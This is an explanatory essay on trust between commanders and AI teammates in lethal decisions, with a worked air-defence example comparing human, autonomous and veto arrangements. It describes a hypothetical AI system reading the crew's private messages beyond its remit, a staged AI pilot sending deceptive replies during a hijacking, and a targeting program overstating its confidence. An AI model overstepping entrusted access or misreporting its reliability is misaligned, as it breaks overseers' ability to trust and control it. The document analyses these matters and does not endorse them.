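# Trust between humans and AI teammates in life-and-death decisions: when a commander should delegate to an autonomous system

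## What it means to delegate a life-and-death decision to a machine

Delegating a life-and-death decision to a machine means giving an AI system the authority to choose and carry out an action that may kill or save people. The person who delegates may be a military commander, a medic or anyone else in charge of an emergency. Researchers call the system an AI teammate when it has its own role in a team and works with people towards a shared goal. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have studied trust in machines since the 1970s. Philosophers, lawyers and military planners have since taken up the same problem.

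In a hypothetical case, a base commander has forty seconds to judge whether an approaching aircraft is an attacker or an airliner. Her AI teammate, which monitors the radar and can fire the base's missiles, offers to engage the aircraft. Shooting down an airliner would kill its passengers, but failing to stop an attacker could kill her own people. The day before, she learned that the same system had been reading the crew's private messages to estimate how tired they were. This has no obvious bearing on whether it can tell aircraft apart, but it may make her hesitate, and it is not immediately clear whether she would be right to.

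### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and delegation

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between how the commander feels about the system, how she uses it, how good it is, and what she has authorised it to do.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. They borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, which means following the machine, accepting its output, or leaving it unchecked. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. The commander, too,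 could trust her AI teammate but run out of time before she answered it.

People also rely on things they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food at the local shop. If they have nowhere else to buy food, they may keep buying it there, with suspicion and anxiety. A commander whose other sensors have failed is in much the same position.

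Not all researchers define trust as Lee and See do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definition Lee and See call the most widely used, describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military human-machine teams, defines trust as confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. The commander could have plenty of that confidence and still be unwilling to risk an airliner full of people on it. If a researcher asked her whether she trusted the system, her answer would not show which of the two meanings she had in mind.

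Trust is an attitude of the one who gives it, while trustworthiness is a property of the one who receives it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. Either can exist without the other. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use both cases to show how reliance goes wrong when trust does not match what the machine can do. Researchers call this match calibration. Conversational systems make a mismatch more likely. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without demonstrated competence. A calm, fluent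 message about the approaching aircraft is therefore weak evidence that the identification is correct.

Delegation means giving another agent the authority to make and carry out a decision within stated limits. A commander who reads the system's identification, believes it and fires the missile herself has relied heavily on the system but has not delegated the decision to it. People can also delegate to someone they do not fully trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust describes parents who lend their teenagers the family car, believing they may well abuse the privilege but hoping they will grow more responsible.

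The limits of delegated authority matter as much as the authority itself. Baier analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person gives another something valued to care for, with some discretion over how to do so. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. On that analysis, the system seems to have overstepped in a similar way by reading the messages. Looking after the crew's fitness for duty may have been part of its job, but private messages were not obviously part of what anyone had entrusted to it.

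Limits that seem clear when someone sets them can also become unclear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether the swarm may attack them one by one, because the officer approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

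### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that the commander cannot trust her AI teammate at all, however reliable it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a chair, which people rely on not to give way, though many philosophers deny that anyone trusts it. Baier argues that people who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them, whereas people who merely rely on someone may be counting on habit, fear or the profit motive. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, Baier writes, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later philosophers have tended to leave out "let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal,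 a reading that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that the other party will perform. Affective accounts add that the other party must act out of good will. Normative accounts instead add that the other party ought to perform and that we may hold them to it. An AI system can satisfy a rational account, because people can have confidence in it, judge it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. The system fails the affective and normative tests because it has no feelings towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) makes the same point about clinical systems, which have no good will towards patients and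 no motive to serve their interests. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) adds that a robot can disappoint people, because it malfunctions or because they overrated it, but cannot betray them, since betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm.

One reply is that trust may not require good will, since people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, as critics of Baier have pointed out. This supports trust in machines less than it might appear to, because we can still hold a stranger to common decency. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replies instead that machines appear to us as something like social others and so attract a "quasi-trust". Ryan answers that quasi-trust is simply misplaced trust, and that it draws attention away from the companies responsible. Ryan's own argument covers only narrow AI, built for specific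 tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. That restriction is somewhat harder to defend for systems that converse and plan across many kinds of work, though wider abilities do not by themselves give a system good will.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) offers the commander the most useful reply. It describes trust in AI as trust in the relationships that users have, through the system, with the developers, deployers and lawmakers behind it. Suppose she feels betrayed because the system read the messages. If Ryan is right, the system is the wrong target for that feeling. But somebody configured it to read them, or neglected to forbid it, and she can reasonably ask what else they configured or neglected.

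The dispute makes little difference to the commander's decision about the aircraft, because whichever word she prefers, she has to estimate what the system will do in the next forty seconds. Under Lee and See's definition, she can do that without deciding whether machines can have good will. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the American military, starts its discussion of trust from the same definition.

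### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe how authority is divided between person and machine by picturing a decision as a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the system can identify the aircraft but can't fire a missile until the commander approves. With a human on the loop, the system starts the engagement and the commander can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the commander has no part in the individual action. She or a superior set the conditions earlier, and the system applies them to whatever arrives. Engineers use finer scales, called levels of automation.

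Just Security compares the "loop" terms with the Pentagon's categories of weapons. A human in the loop corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A human on the loop is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

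These labels describe what a machine is allowed to do at least as much as what it can do. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The commander's AI teammate may be just as capable of firing alone, and accepting its offer would give it permission to do so.

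A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that the image of a human in the loop falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. Nobody supervises an artillery shell after it is fired, for example. The commentary instead emphasises the human judgment that goes into authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), similarly requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper saying that no single level fits every case. Commanders must therefore still judge what is appropriate in each case. In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed writing the phrase into law, according to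 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Advice and authority

When an AI system only gives advice, a person still makes the decision. If the system reports that the aircraft is probably an attacker, the commander can weigh that against the radio silence, the flight schedule and her own sense of the situation, and can reject it. When she delegates the decision, the system acts on its own conclusion. She therefore has to judge in advance how it will behave, including when it has misread the facts and she cannot catch the mistake.

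The gap narrows when time is short. If the commander cannot check the identification in forty seconds, her formal approval adds a delay but hardly any judgment, and the system is in effect making the decision.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future.

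Most experiments test advice, which limits their use to a commander deciding whether to delegate. Konaev and colleagues list willingness to take a system's advice and act on it among the usual behavioural measures of trust, and the National Academies found that many studies treat trust as reliance on another agent or compliance with it. An advice experiment cannot show whether someone who follows advice readily because they keep the final decision would refuse to give up that decision or be relieved to do so.

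A few studies give the machine a job of its own. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues put sixty people into thirty teams that had to photograph targets from a simulated drone. One participant navigated and the other took the photographs. The pilot was presented as an AI but was a trained experimenter following a script. The researchers then staged failures, including a hijacking in which the drone flew to an enemy waypoint while the pilot sent deceptive replies. Under these conditions, the two humans' trust in each other rose and their trust in the AI pilot fell. The fall is unsurprising, since some of the failures were the pilot's own. Unlike advice experiments, the study captures dependence on a machine that is already flying the aircraft, although the worst outcome was a missed photograph.

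### What sets these decisions apart

Most of what people know about trusting machines comes from settings where mistakes are survivable and users can learn from them. Someone whose alarm clock fails, for example, can buy another. The commander cannot test the system on real airliners, and no later correction can undo the deaths a wrong decision causes. She may never have seen the system face a real attack, so she has to estimate its reliability from tests, exercises and other people's reports.

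The facts are uncertain too, and in war the enemy creates some of the uncertainty deliberately. Konaev and colleagues describe the military environment as "inherently adversarial, uncertain, and lethal", and note that an opponent can manipulate a machine-learning system into misreading what its sensors record. An attacker also benefits from looking like an airliner. More time would normally help the commander resolve this uncertainty, but she has little, and an attacker gets closer while she questions the system.

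Two experienced commanders who knew that the aircraft had a one in three chance of being an attacker could still disagree about whether to fire, because they weigh the passengers against the crew differently, or because one thinks it worse to kill civilians than to fail to protect soldiers. A medic with one unit of blood and two casualties, one of them from the medic's own unit, faces the same kind of choice. The National Academies describe the conflict between keeping civilians safe and accomplishing the mission, and note that people may distrust an AI system that performs well because it acts on wider information than they have and seems to pursue different goals. Engineers can measure how often the commander's system mistakes an airliner for a bomber, but they can't determine by testing how many passengers' lives it should risk to protect her crew.

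## Calculating whether to hand over the decision

The commander could estimate how many people would die, on average, if she decided alone, if the system decided alone, or if both had to agree. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a test of this kind for choosing between a person and an automatic system. It requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for each, the probability of a failure, and the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones. The same test works for an unidentified aircraft if harm is measured in deaths.

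### The commander, the system and the veto

Suppose that, based on intelligence reports, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 0.7 before anyone examines the radar track. If the base holds fire on an attacker (a miss), 20 people on the ground die. If it fires on an airliner (a false alarm), the 100 people on board die. In exercises, the commander has detected 80% of attackers and mistaken 10% of airliners for attackers. The system has detected 95% of attackers and mistaken 4% of airliners for attackers.

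To get the expected number of deaths, she multiplies the chance of each mistake by the deaths it causes and adds the results:

- Commander alone: (0.7 × 0.20 × 20) + (0.3 × 0.10 × 100) = 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8
- System alone: (0.7 × 0.05 × 20) + (0.3 × 0.04 × 100) = 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9

These figures, including the 1.9 deaths, are averages over many encounters like this one. Each encounter ends with no deaths, 20 or 100, not counting the attacker's crew. Never firing would result in 14 deaths on average, and always firing would result in 30.

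On these figures, the commander should let the system decide. She may prefer a compromise in which the system can fire only if she agrees. The pair then fires at an attacker only when both detect it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, this happens 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95). They miss the other 24%, more than either would miss alone, but they fire at only 0.4% of airliners (0.10 × 0.04). Expected deaths are 3.36 + 0.12 = 3.48, fewer than with the commander alone but nearly twice as many as with the system alone.

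The veto would lead to more deaths because the commander would use it mostly on real attackers. In a thousand encounters, she would block about 11 shots at airliners, saving 1,080 lives, and 133 shots at attackers, losing 2,660. Firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 83%, the point at which firing and holding fire would each lead to 16.7 deaths on average. When the system identifies an attacker and the commander thinks it is an airliner, the chance that it is hostile is still 92%, so a commander who understood the figures would never use the veto.

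*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off to the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who in the 1980s compared organisations where everyone must approve a proposal with organisations where one approval is enough. Requiring everyone's approval rejects more bad proposals but also more good ones, so the better structure depends on which mistake does more harm and how often each would occur.

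### Conditions that nobody tested

Now suppose the aircraft arrives in conditions the testers never tried, such as heavy jamming or an unusual flight path, and the system's false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 20%. The system still detects 95% of attackers, and the commander's rates stay the same.

| Who decides | Expected deaths, conditions as tested | Expected deaths, untested conditions |
|---|---|---|
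| Commander alone | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| System alone | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| System fires only if commander agrees | 3.48 | 3.96 |

The system alone has gone from the best choice to the worst, and the veto is now the best. This is because in a thousand encounters the commander would now block 54 shots at airliners instead of 11, while still wrongly sparing 133 attackers. If the system wants to shoot down an aircraft and she disagrees, the chance that it is hostile is now only 71%, which is too low to justify firing.

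Whether the veto reduces expected deaths depends on the system's false-alarm rate, *f*. Expected deaths are 0.7 + 30*f* if the system acts alone. With a veto they are 3.36 + 3*f*, because the commander stops nine out of ten of the system's false alarms. The two are equal when 27*f* = 2.66, which makes *f* just under 10%. Below that rate she should let the system act alone, and above it she should keep the veto. She therefore only needs to know whether the rate is above or below about 10%.

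*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) reports the same pattern in a more general analysis. It uses signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions about noisy evidence, in which a number called *d′* measures how well a person or an alarm can tell a signal from noise. A person and an alarm that each score 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm scores 2, the same person adds almost nothing, since together they can reach at most 2.06, and overruling the alarm too often makes the result worse. The commander scores about 2.1. The system scores about 3.4 in tested conditions and 2.5 in untested ones, so her second opinion becomes worth having when the system's score falls towards hers.

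Even at 2.5, the system can tell attackers from airliners slightly better than she can. It does worse alone because it fires too readily, given that a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. Berger and colleagues point out that engineers can choose which kind of error a machine-learning model is more likely to make. If they could make this one require stronger evidence before firing, the expected deaths in untested conditions would fall from 6.7 to roughly 4.3 under Meyer and Kuchar's simplifying assumptions, but the engineers would have to know that the conditions had changed.

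A good average can hide this problem. If one encounter in ten happens in untested conditions, the system's overall false-alarm rate is 5.6%, well below the crossover. A commander who must choose one rule for every encounter should therefore let the system act alone, with an average loss of 2.38 lives. But the 5.6% rate does not apply to an encounter she knows is happening in untested conditions. If she can recognise those encounters and uses her veto only in them, the average loss falls to about 2.1 lives.

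Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why averages can also make a system look better than its users will find it. If a bridge's spans alternate between two metres and eight metres, and the long spans are dangerous, the average span is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users of an AI system similarly run into the gaps in its knowledge more than a count of the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of supports shortens every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In war, the enemy can also look for the gaps and attack there.

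Military systems have shown drops like the one in the invented case. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the American targeting system Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were right 84% of the time. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program had performed well under perfect conditions until a subtle change made its performance drop sharply. Current systems are much more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to how the commander's system would perform. But the general's example shows why she shouldn't take the system's own confidence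 as proof that it is working in familiar conditions.

### When both make the same mistake

The figures for the veto assume that the commander and the system err independently. If both rely on the same radar track, whatever misleads one will often mislead the other.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) illustrates the effect with two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong 4% of the time and exactly one is wrong 32% of the time. As the errors overlap more, cases with one wrong belief are replaced, in equal numbers, by cases with two and cases with none. If the errors always coincide, both beliefs are wrong 20% of the time.

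When the commander holds a veto, shared errors reduce misses, because the pair misses an attacker if either of them fails to detect it. But shared errors also make the pair more likely to shoot down an airliner, which happens only if both are wrong. Suppose that in untested conditions the commander's errors overlap with the system's as far as their different error rates allow. Together they miss 20% of attackers instead of 24%, but they fire at 10% of airliners instead of 2%. Expected deaths rise from 3.96 to 5.8, the same as if she decided without the system. If she simply copies the system's answer, her veto has no effect and expected deaths rise to 6.7.

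Separate screens would not solve the problem if both relied on the same bad information. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that American planners had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, Air Force Times reported. A second person who checked the target against the same intelligence would probably have approved it.

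Overlap can also do harm when the commander makes the final decision with the system's report as advice. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as an airliner to produce a particular radar track. Seeing that track raises her estimate of the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 70% to 82%, just short of the 83% needed to justify firing. The system then reports that the aircraft looks hostile, based only on the same track. If she counts the report as separate evidence of equal strength, her estimate rises to 90% and she fires. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

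*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that an informative signal cannot, on average, harm a perfect reasoner who shares the goals of its source, but can harm someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make that person less accurate by giving them more evidence to count twice. Trusting the AI a little less than it deserves can then partly correct the error. Experiments on how people actually use advice and vetoes show that they often give machines too much weight or too little.

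A second officer could help if the commander can find one within forty seconds. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine decide independently, and that a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If the second officer is as good as the commander and errs independently of both the commander and the machine, expected deaths fall to 1.3 in tested conditions and about 2.2 in untested ones, which is better than every arrangement in the table. When Berger and colleagues tried the method on six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos, it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people. However, they also cite evidence that people's decisions resemble other people's more than a machine's, so the second officer is likely to share some of the commander's mistakes.

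### Accuracy, value match and reach

So far the system has differed from the commander only in how well it identifies aircraft. It might also rank the outcomes differently. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should weigh three things: its accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. They point out that people already delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs. For example, clients hand their savings to financial advisers because the advisers know more, even though the advisers charge fees the clients would rather not pay.

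Suppose the system counts the loss of an airliner as equivalent to 40 deaths instead of 100. It will fire whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 67%, while the commander would wait for 83%. If the evidence usually leaves the chance near 5% or near 98%, the two will nearly always agree, and the difference in values will do almost no harm. If the chance is 75%, the system will fire, with an expected loss of 25 lives, although holding fire would have had an expected loss of 15. The harm from a given mismatch therefore depends on how often the chance falls between the two thresholds.

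Better information doesn't always make up for a difference in values. In one example in the paper, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob may look in another box first, which rules out one of the three values, but he also values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Alice loses 1.67 on average through her own mistakes and would lose 1.75 through Bob's, so she should keep the decision, though only by a small margin.

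Reach determines which decisions an agent can make. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. Bob's two extra boxes contain only gains. If both choose sensibly among the boxes they can reach, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so she does better by letting him act. Similarly, the commander's system might be able to contact the aircraft on several frequencies at once, or wait longer before firing because it can launch missiles faster than she could order a launch. It might also be able to attack aircraft far beyond the base's defences, and so make mistakes that she could not have made.

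### Every decision or one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish universal delegation, in which a person would hand over any decision, from context-specific delegation, in which they would hand over decisions of a certain kind. The conditions for universal delegation are very strict, even if the person and the AI have the same values.

The argument builds on Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), *Deference Done Better*, a paper about when to adopt an expert's opinions. It compares deferring to an expert with giving them power of attorney: you defer if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with your own. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. You totally trust an expert if, whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your own estimate becomes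 at least that number too. In symbols, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

*E*(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

where *E* is your own expectation. If the system estimates at least a 90% chance that the aircraft is hostile, a commander who totally trusts it will also put the chance at 90% or more. The same must hold for its estimates of everything else.

An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how an expert can earn this trust without ever being certain. The world is in one of two states, *a* or *b*, which a person thinks are equally likely. The AI is 80% confident of *a* when *a* is true and 90% confident of *b* when *b* is true. The person must bet on one state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If she chooses for herself, she can expect to break even. The AI will bet on the true state in either case, so delegating always wins 1.

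The same example can use an attacker for *a*, an airliner for *b*, and the commander's stakes instead of an even bet. The AI then holds fire even when the aircraft is an attacker, because its 80% confidence is below the 83% needed to fire. The commander, at 50% confidence, would also have held fire, so delegating makes no difference here. Total trust guarantees only that, on average, the commander does no worse by delegating than by deciding for herself.

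When the person and the AI may also differ in values, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result. A person can rationally delegate every decision only if, after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, she would agree with its preferences between any two actions. If there is some situation in which she would prefer one action and the AI another, one can construct a choice that matters only in that situation. Delegating that choice can only make things worse for her, so she cannot rationally delegate every decision.

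Nobody has to delegate every possible choice, though. Suppose someone will be offered a bet on whether it rains, and thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%. She believes the adviser is so overcautious that it will certainly rain if the answer is 60% and certainly stay dry if it is 40%. She should let the adviser handle the bet whatever the stakes, because she will never do worse on average and will sometimes do better. They would still disagree about some bets. If the adviser says 60%, she would risk 90 pence to win 10 on rain, but the adviser would refuse.

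The commander's discovery about the messages is good evidence that the system, or whoever configured it, weighs privacy differently from the crew. That is a strong reason not to let the system decide everything on the base. But it only counts against letting the system identify aircraft if she has some reason to think the same difference affects that decision too.

To compare delegating with deciding alone, Herrmann and colleagues reduce each decision to a gamble that a person or an AI can accept or reject. It is a mistake to accept a gamble that turns out badly or to reject one that would have turned out well. They measure each mistake by the size of the avoidable loss or missed gain, average this amount over the possible states of the world and the gambles likely to arise, and recommend delegating if the AI's average is no higher than the person's. The commander's calculation is a simple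 case of this method. Compared with holding fire, firing gains 20 lives if the aircraft is an attacker and loses 100 if it is an airliner, and the method gives the same 5.8 and 1.9. If the AI's reach exposes it to different gambles, the score also has to include the gains from correct decisions, since an agent with better opportunities may make larger mistakes and still leave everyone better off.

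The theorems assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and always choose the action with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks. They treat the results as a benchmark and argue that universal delegation is hard to justify even with perfectly rational agents, and will be harder to justify with opaque ones.

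### Unknown inputs, scarce data and adding up deaths

One objection is that the commander will never have numbers this neat. Intelligence officers may disagree about the 0.7, her own error rates may be unmeasured, and nobody can tell her the system's false-alarm rate in conditions where it has never operated.

The commander can still work out which numbers would change her decision. In tested conditions, the system alone does better than the veto as long as the chance of an attack is above about 50%. In untested conditions, the veto does better until that chance reaches about 83%. It therefore hardly matters whether the chance is 65% or 75%. If she can't tell which conditions she is in, the veto becomes the better choice once she puts the chance that they are untested above about 37%. A commander who cared only about avoiding the worst average would keep the veto in any case, since its averages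 are 3.48 in tested conditions and 3.96 in untested ones, while the system's are 1.9 and 6.7.

Some errors in the inputs do matter a great deal. If only one such aircraft in a hundred is an attacker, as might be true in peacetime, letting the system decide alone would lead to about 4 deaths per encounter, compared with 0.2 if it never fired. A system that should decide alone during an air raid could therefore be far too dangerous to leave switched on a week later, if attacks have become rare.

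Shared errors also limit how much a commander can protect herself by combining her judgement with an AI's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person who doesn't know how good an AI's predictions are can still be guaranteed that using them will help on average. If the AI tends to err where the person doesn't, a cautious rule can provide that guarantee, as long as the predictions carry at least some known minimum of information. If the two tend to err together, the AI has to be good enough, and the person's own information poor enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors tended to coincide. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

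Real attacks are rare, which makes the data problem worse, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that learning whom to trust by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. False alarms are easier to study than misses because airliners fly every day. Engineers can run the system on civilian traffic with its missiles disconnected and count how often it would have fired. If it ignores 29 independently chosen airliners in a row, they can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below the 10% crossover. To show that the rate is below 4%, they would need about 74. These are small numbers, but the test airliners have to resemble the ones the system will meet during an attack, so even thousands of tests in normal conditions would not show how it performs when pilots may change course suddenly and jamming may hide their signals.

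Finally, some people object to adding up deaths at all. The commander can address part of this objection by changing the weights. If she thinks it worse to kill a passenger than to fail to save one of her own people, she can count each passenger's death as two. In tested conditions, the system alone remains the best choice until she counts each passenger's death as about two and a half. But many philosophers hold that some killings are wrong whatever the total, and changing the weights does not answer their objection.

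Even a commander who agrees with those philosophers needs the error rates. Suppose she refuses any arrangement that would shoot down more than one airliner in a hundred, however many lives it saved. In tested conditions, that limit rules out the system alone (four in a hundred) and her own unaided judgement (ten), but permits the veto (0.4). In untested conditions, the veto's rate rises to two in a hundred, so none of the options in the table is acceptable and she would have to hold fire, with an average loss of 14 lives.

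## Approval, veto and automatic action

The commander's calculation compared deciding herself, letting the system decide, and letting the system fire only if she agrees. Engineers have used finer distinctions since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and then informs the person, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

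At level 5, management by consent (human in the loop), the system acts only if the commander approves, while at level 6, management by exception (human on the loop), it acts unless she vetoes. The difference matters when she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is distracted, cut off or still thinking. On the earlier figures, if she never answered, consent would lead to an average of 14 deaths per encounter, because the system would never fire. Under exception, the system would in effect decide alone, and the average would be 1.9 deaths in tested conditions and 6.7 in untested ones. Consent would be much safer in peacetime, when attackers are rare. The right default therefore depends on how likely an attack is, apart from the separate question of whether anyone should treat her silence as permission.

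In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The commander's radar finds aircraft without her help, so the first stage is highly automated. If the system also works out that an aircraft is probably hostile but she chooses the response, the second stage is highly automated and the third is not.

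Crews can switch between some of these settings on the same equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which have very similar modes. In manual identification, a person labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using evidence such as its position, speed and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In automatic identification, the system assigns the label. In another mode, the system picks out the threats and a person fires. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets conditions set beforehand, and a person can halt the engagement.

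### Whether there is time to approve

Approval is only useful if the commander can reach a judgement before it is too late to fire. Suppose her radar detects an approaching aircraft 30 kilometres away, and her missile has to hit it at least 10 kilometres out, before the aircraft can release a weapon. At 250 metres a second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, the aircraft covers the 20 kilometres between those points in 80 seconds. The radar needs 20 seconds to establish a steady track, and the missile needs another 20 to launch and reach its target, which leaves the commander 40 seconds to decide.

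She needs about 10 seconds to take in the alert, 20 to check the radio and the flight schedule, and 5 to decide and give the order. A faster target, such as a supersonic missile, would leave her much less time.

| | Aircraft at 250 m/s | Missile at 400 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 20 km | 80 s | 50 s |
| Establishing a track | 20 s | 20 s |
| Launch and flight of her own missile | 20 s | 20 s |
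| Time left for the commander | 40 s | 10 s |
| Time she needs | 35 s | 35 s |

With the aircraft, the commander can approve the shot with five seconds to spare, unless a second aircraft appears at the same time. With the missile, she has time to press a button but not to check anything. A veto wouldn't help, because finding a good reason to stop a shot takes as long as finding a good reason to allow it. A better radar would help, but it would have to detect the missile 10 kilometres further out to give her 35 seconds.

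She can also make some decisions before anything appears on the radar. For example, she might authorise the system to fire without her approval, until midnight, at anything within 30 kilometres of the base that is approaching faster than an airliner can fly. The distance limit stops the system from attacking faraway aircraft that are no threat to her. The time limit ends the permission even if nobody remembers to withdraw it after the raids stop. The speed threshold excludes airliners. Slower aircraft would still need her approval, and they leave her time to give it.

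Her rule protects airline passengers only if the system measures speed correctly. It doesn't protect a friendly fighter pilot returning to base with a broken transponder, because allied fighters can also fly faster than airliners.

### What more automation does to the person

The commander assumed in her calculation that her error rates stay the same whether she works alone or supervises a machine, so that she detects 80% of attackers either way. Experiments suggest that this overestimates her performance as a supervisor, because people who leave more of a task to automation tend to do worse when they have to take it over again.

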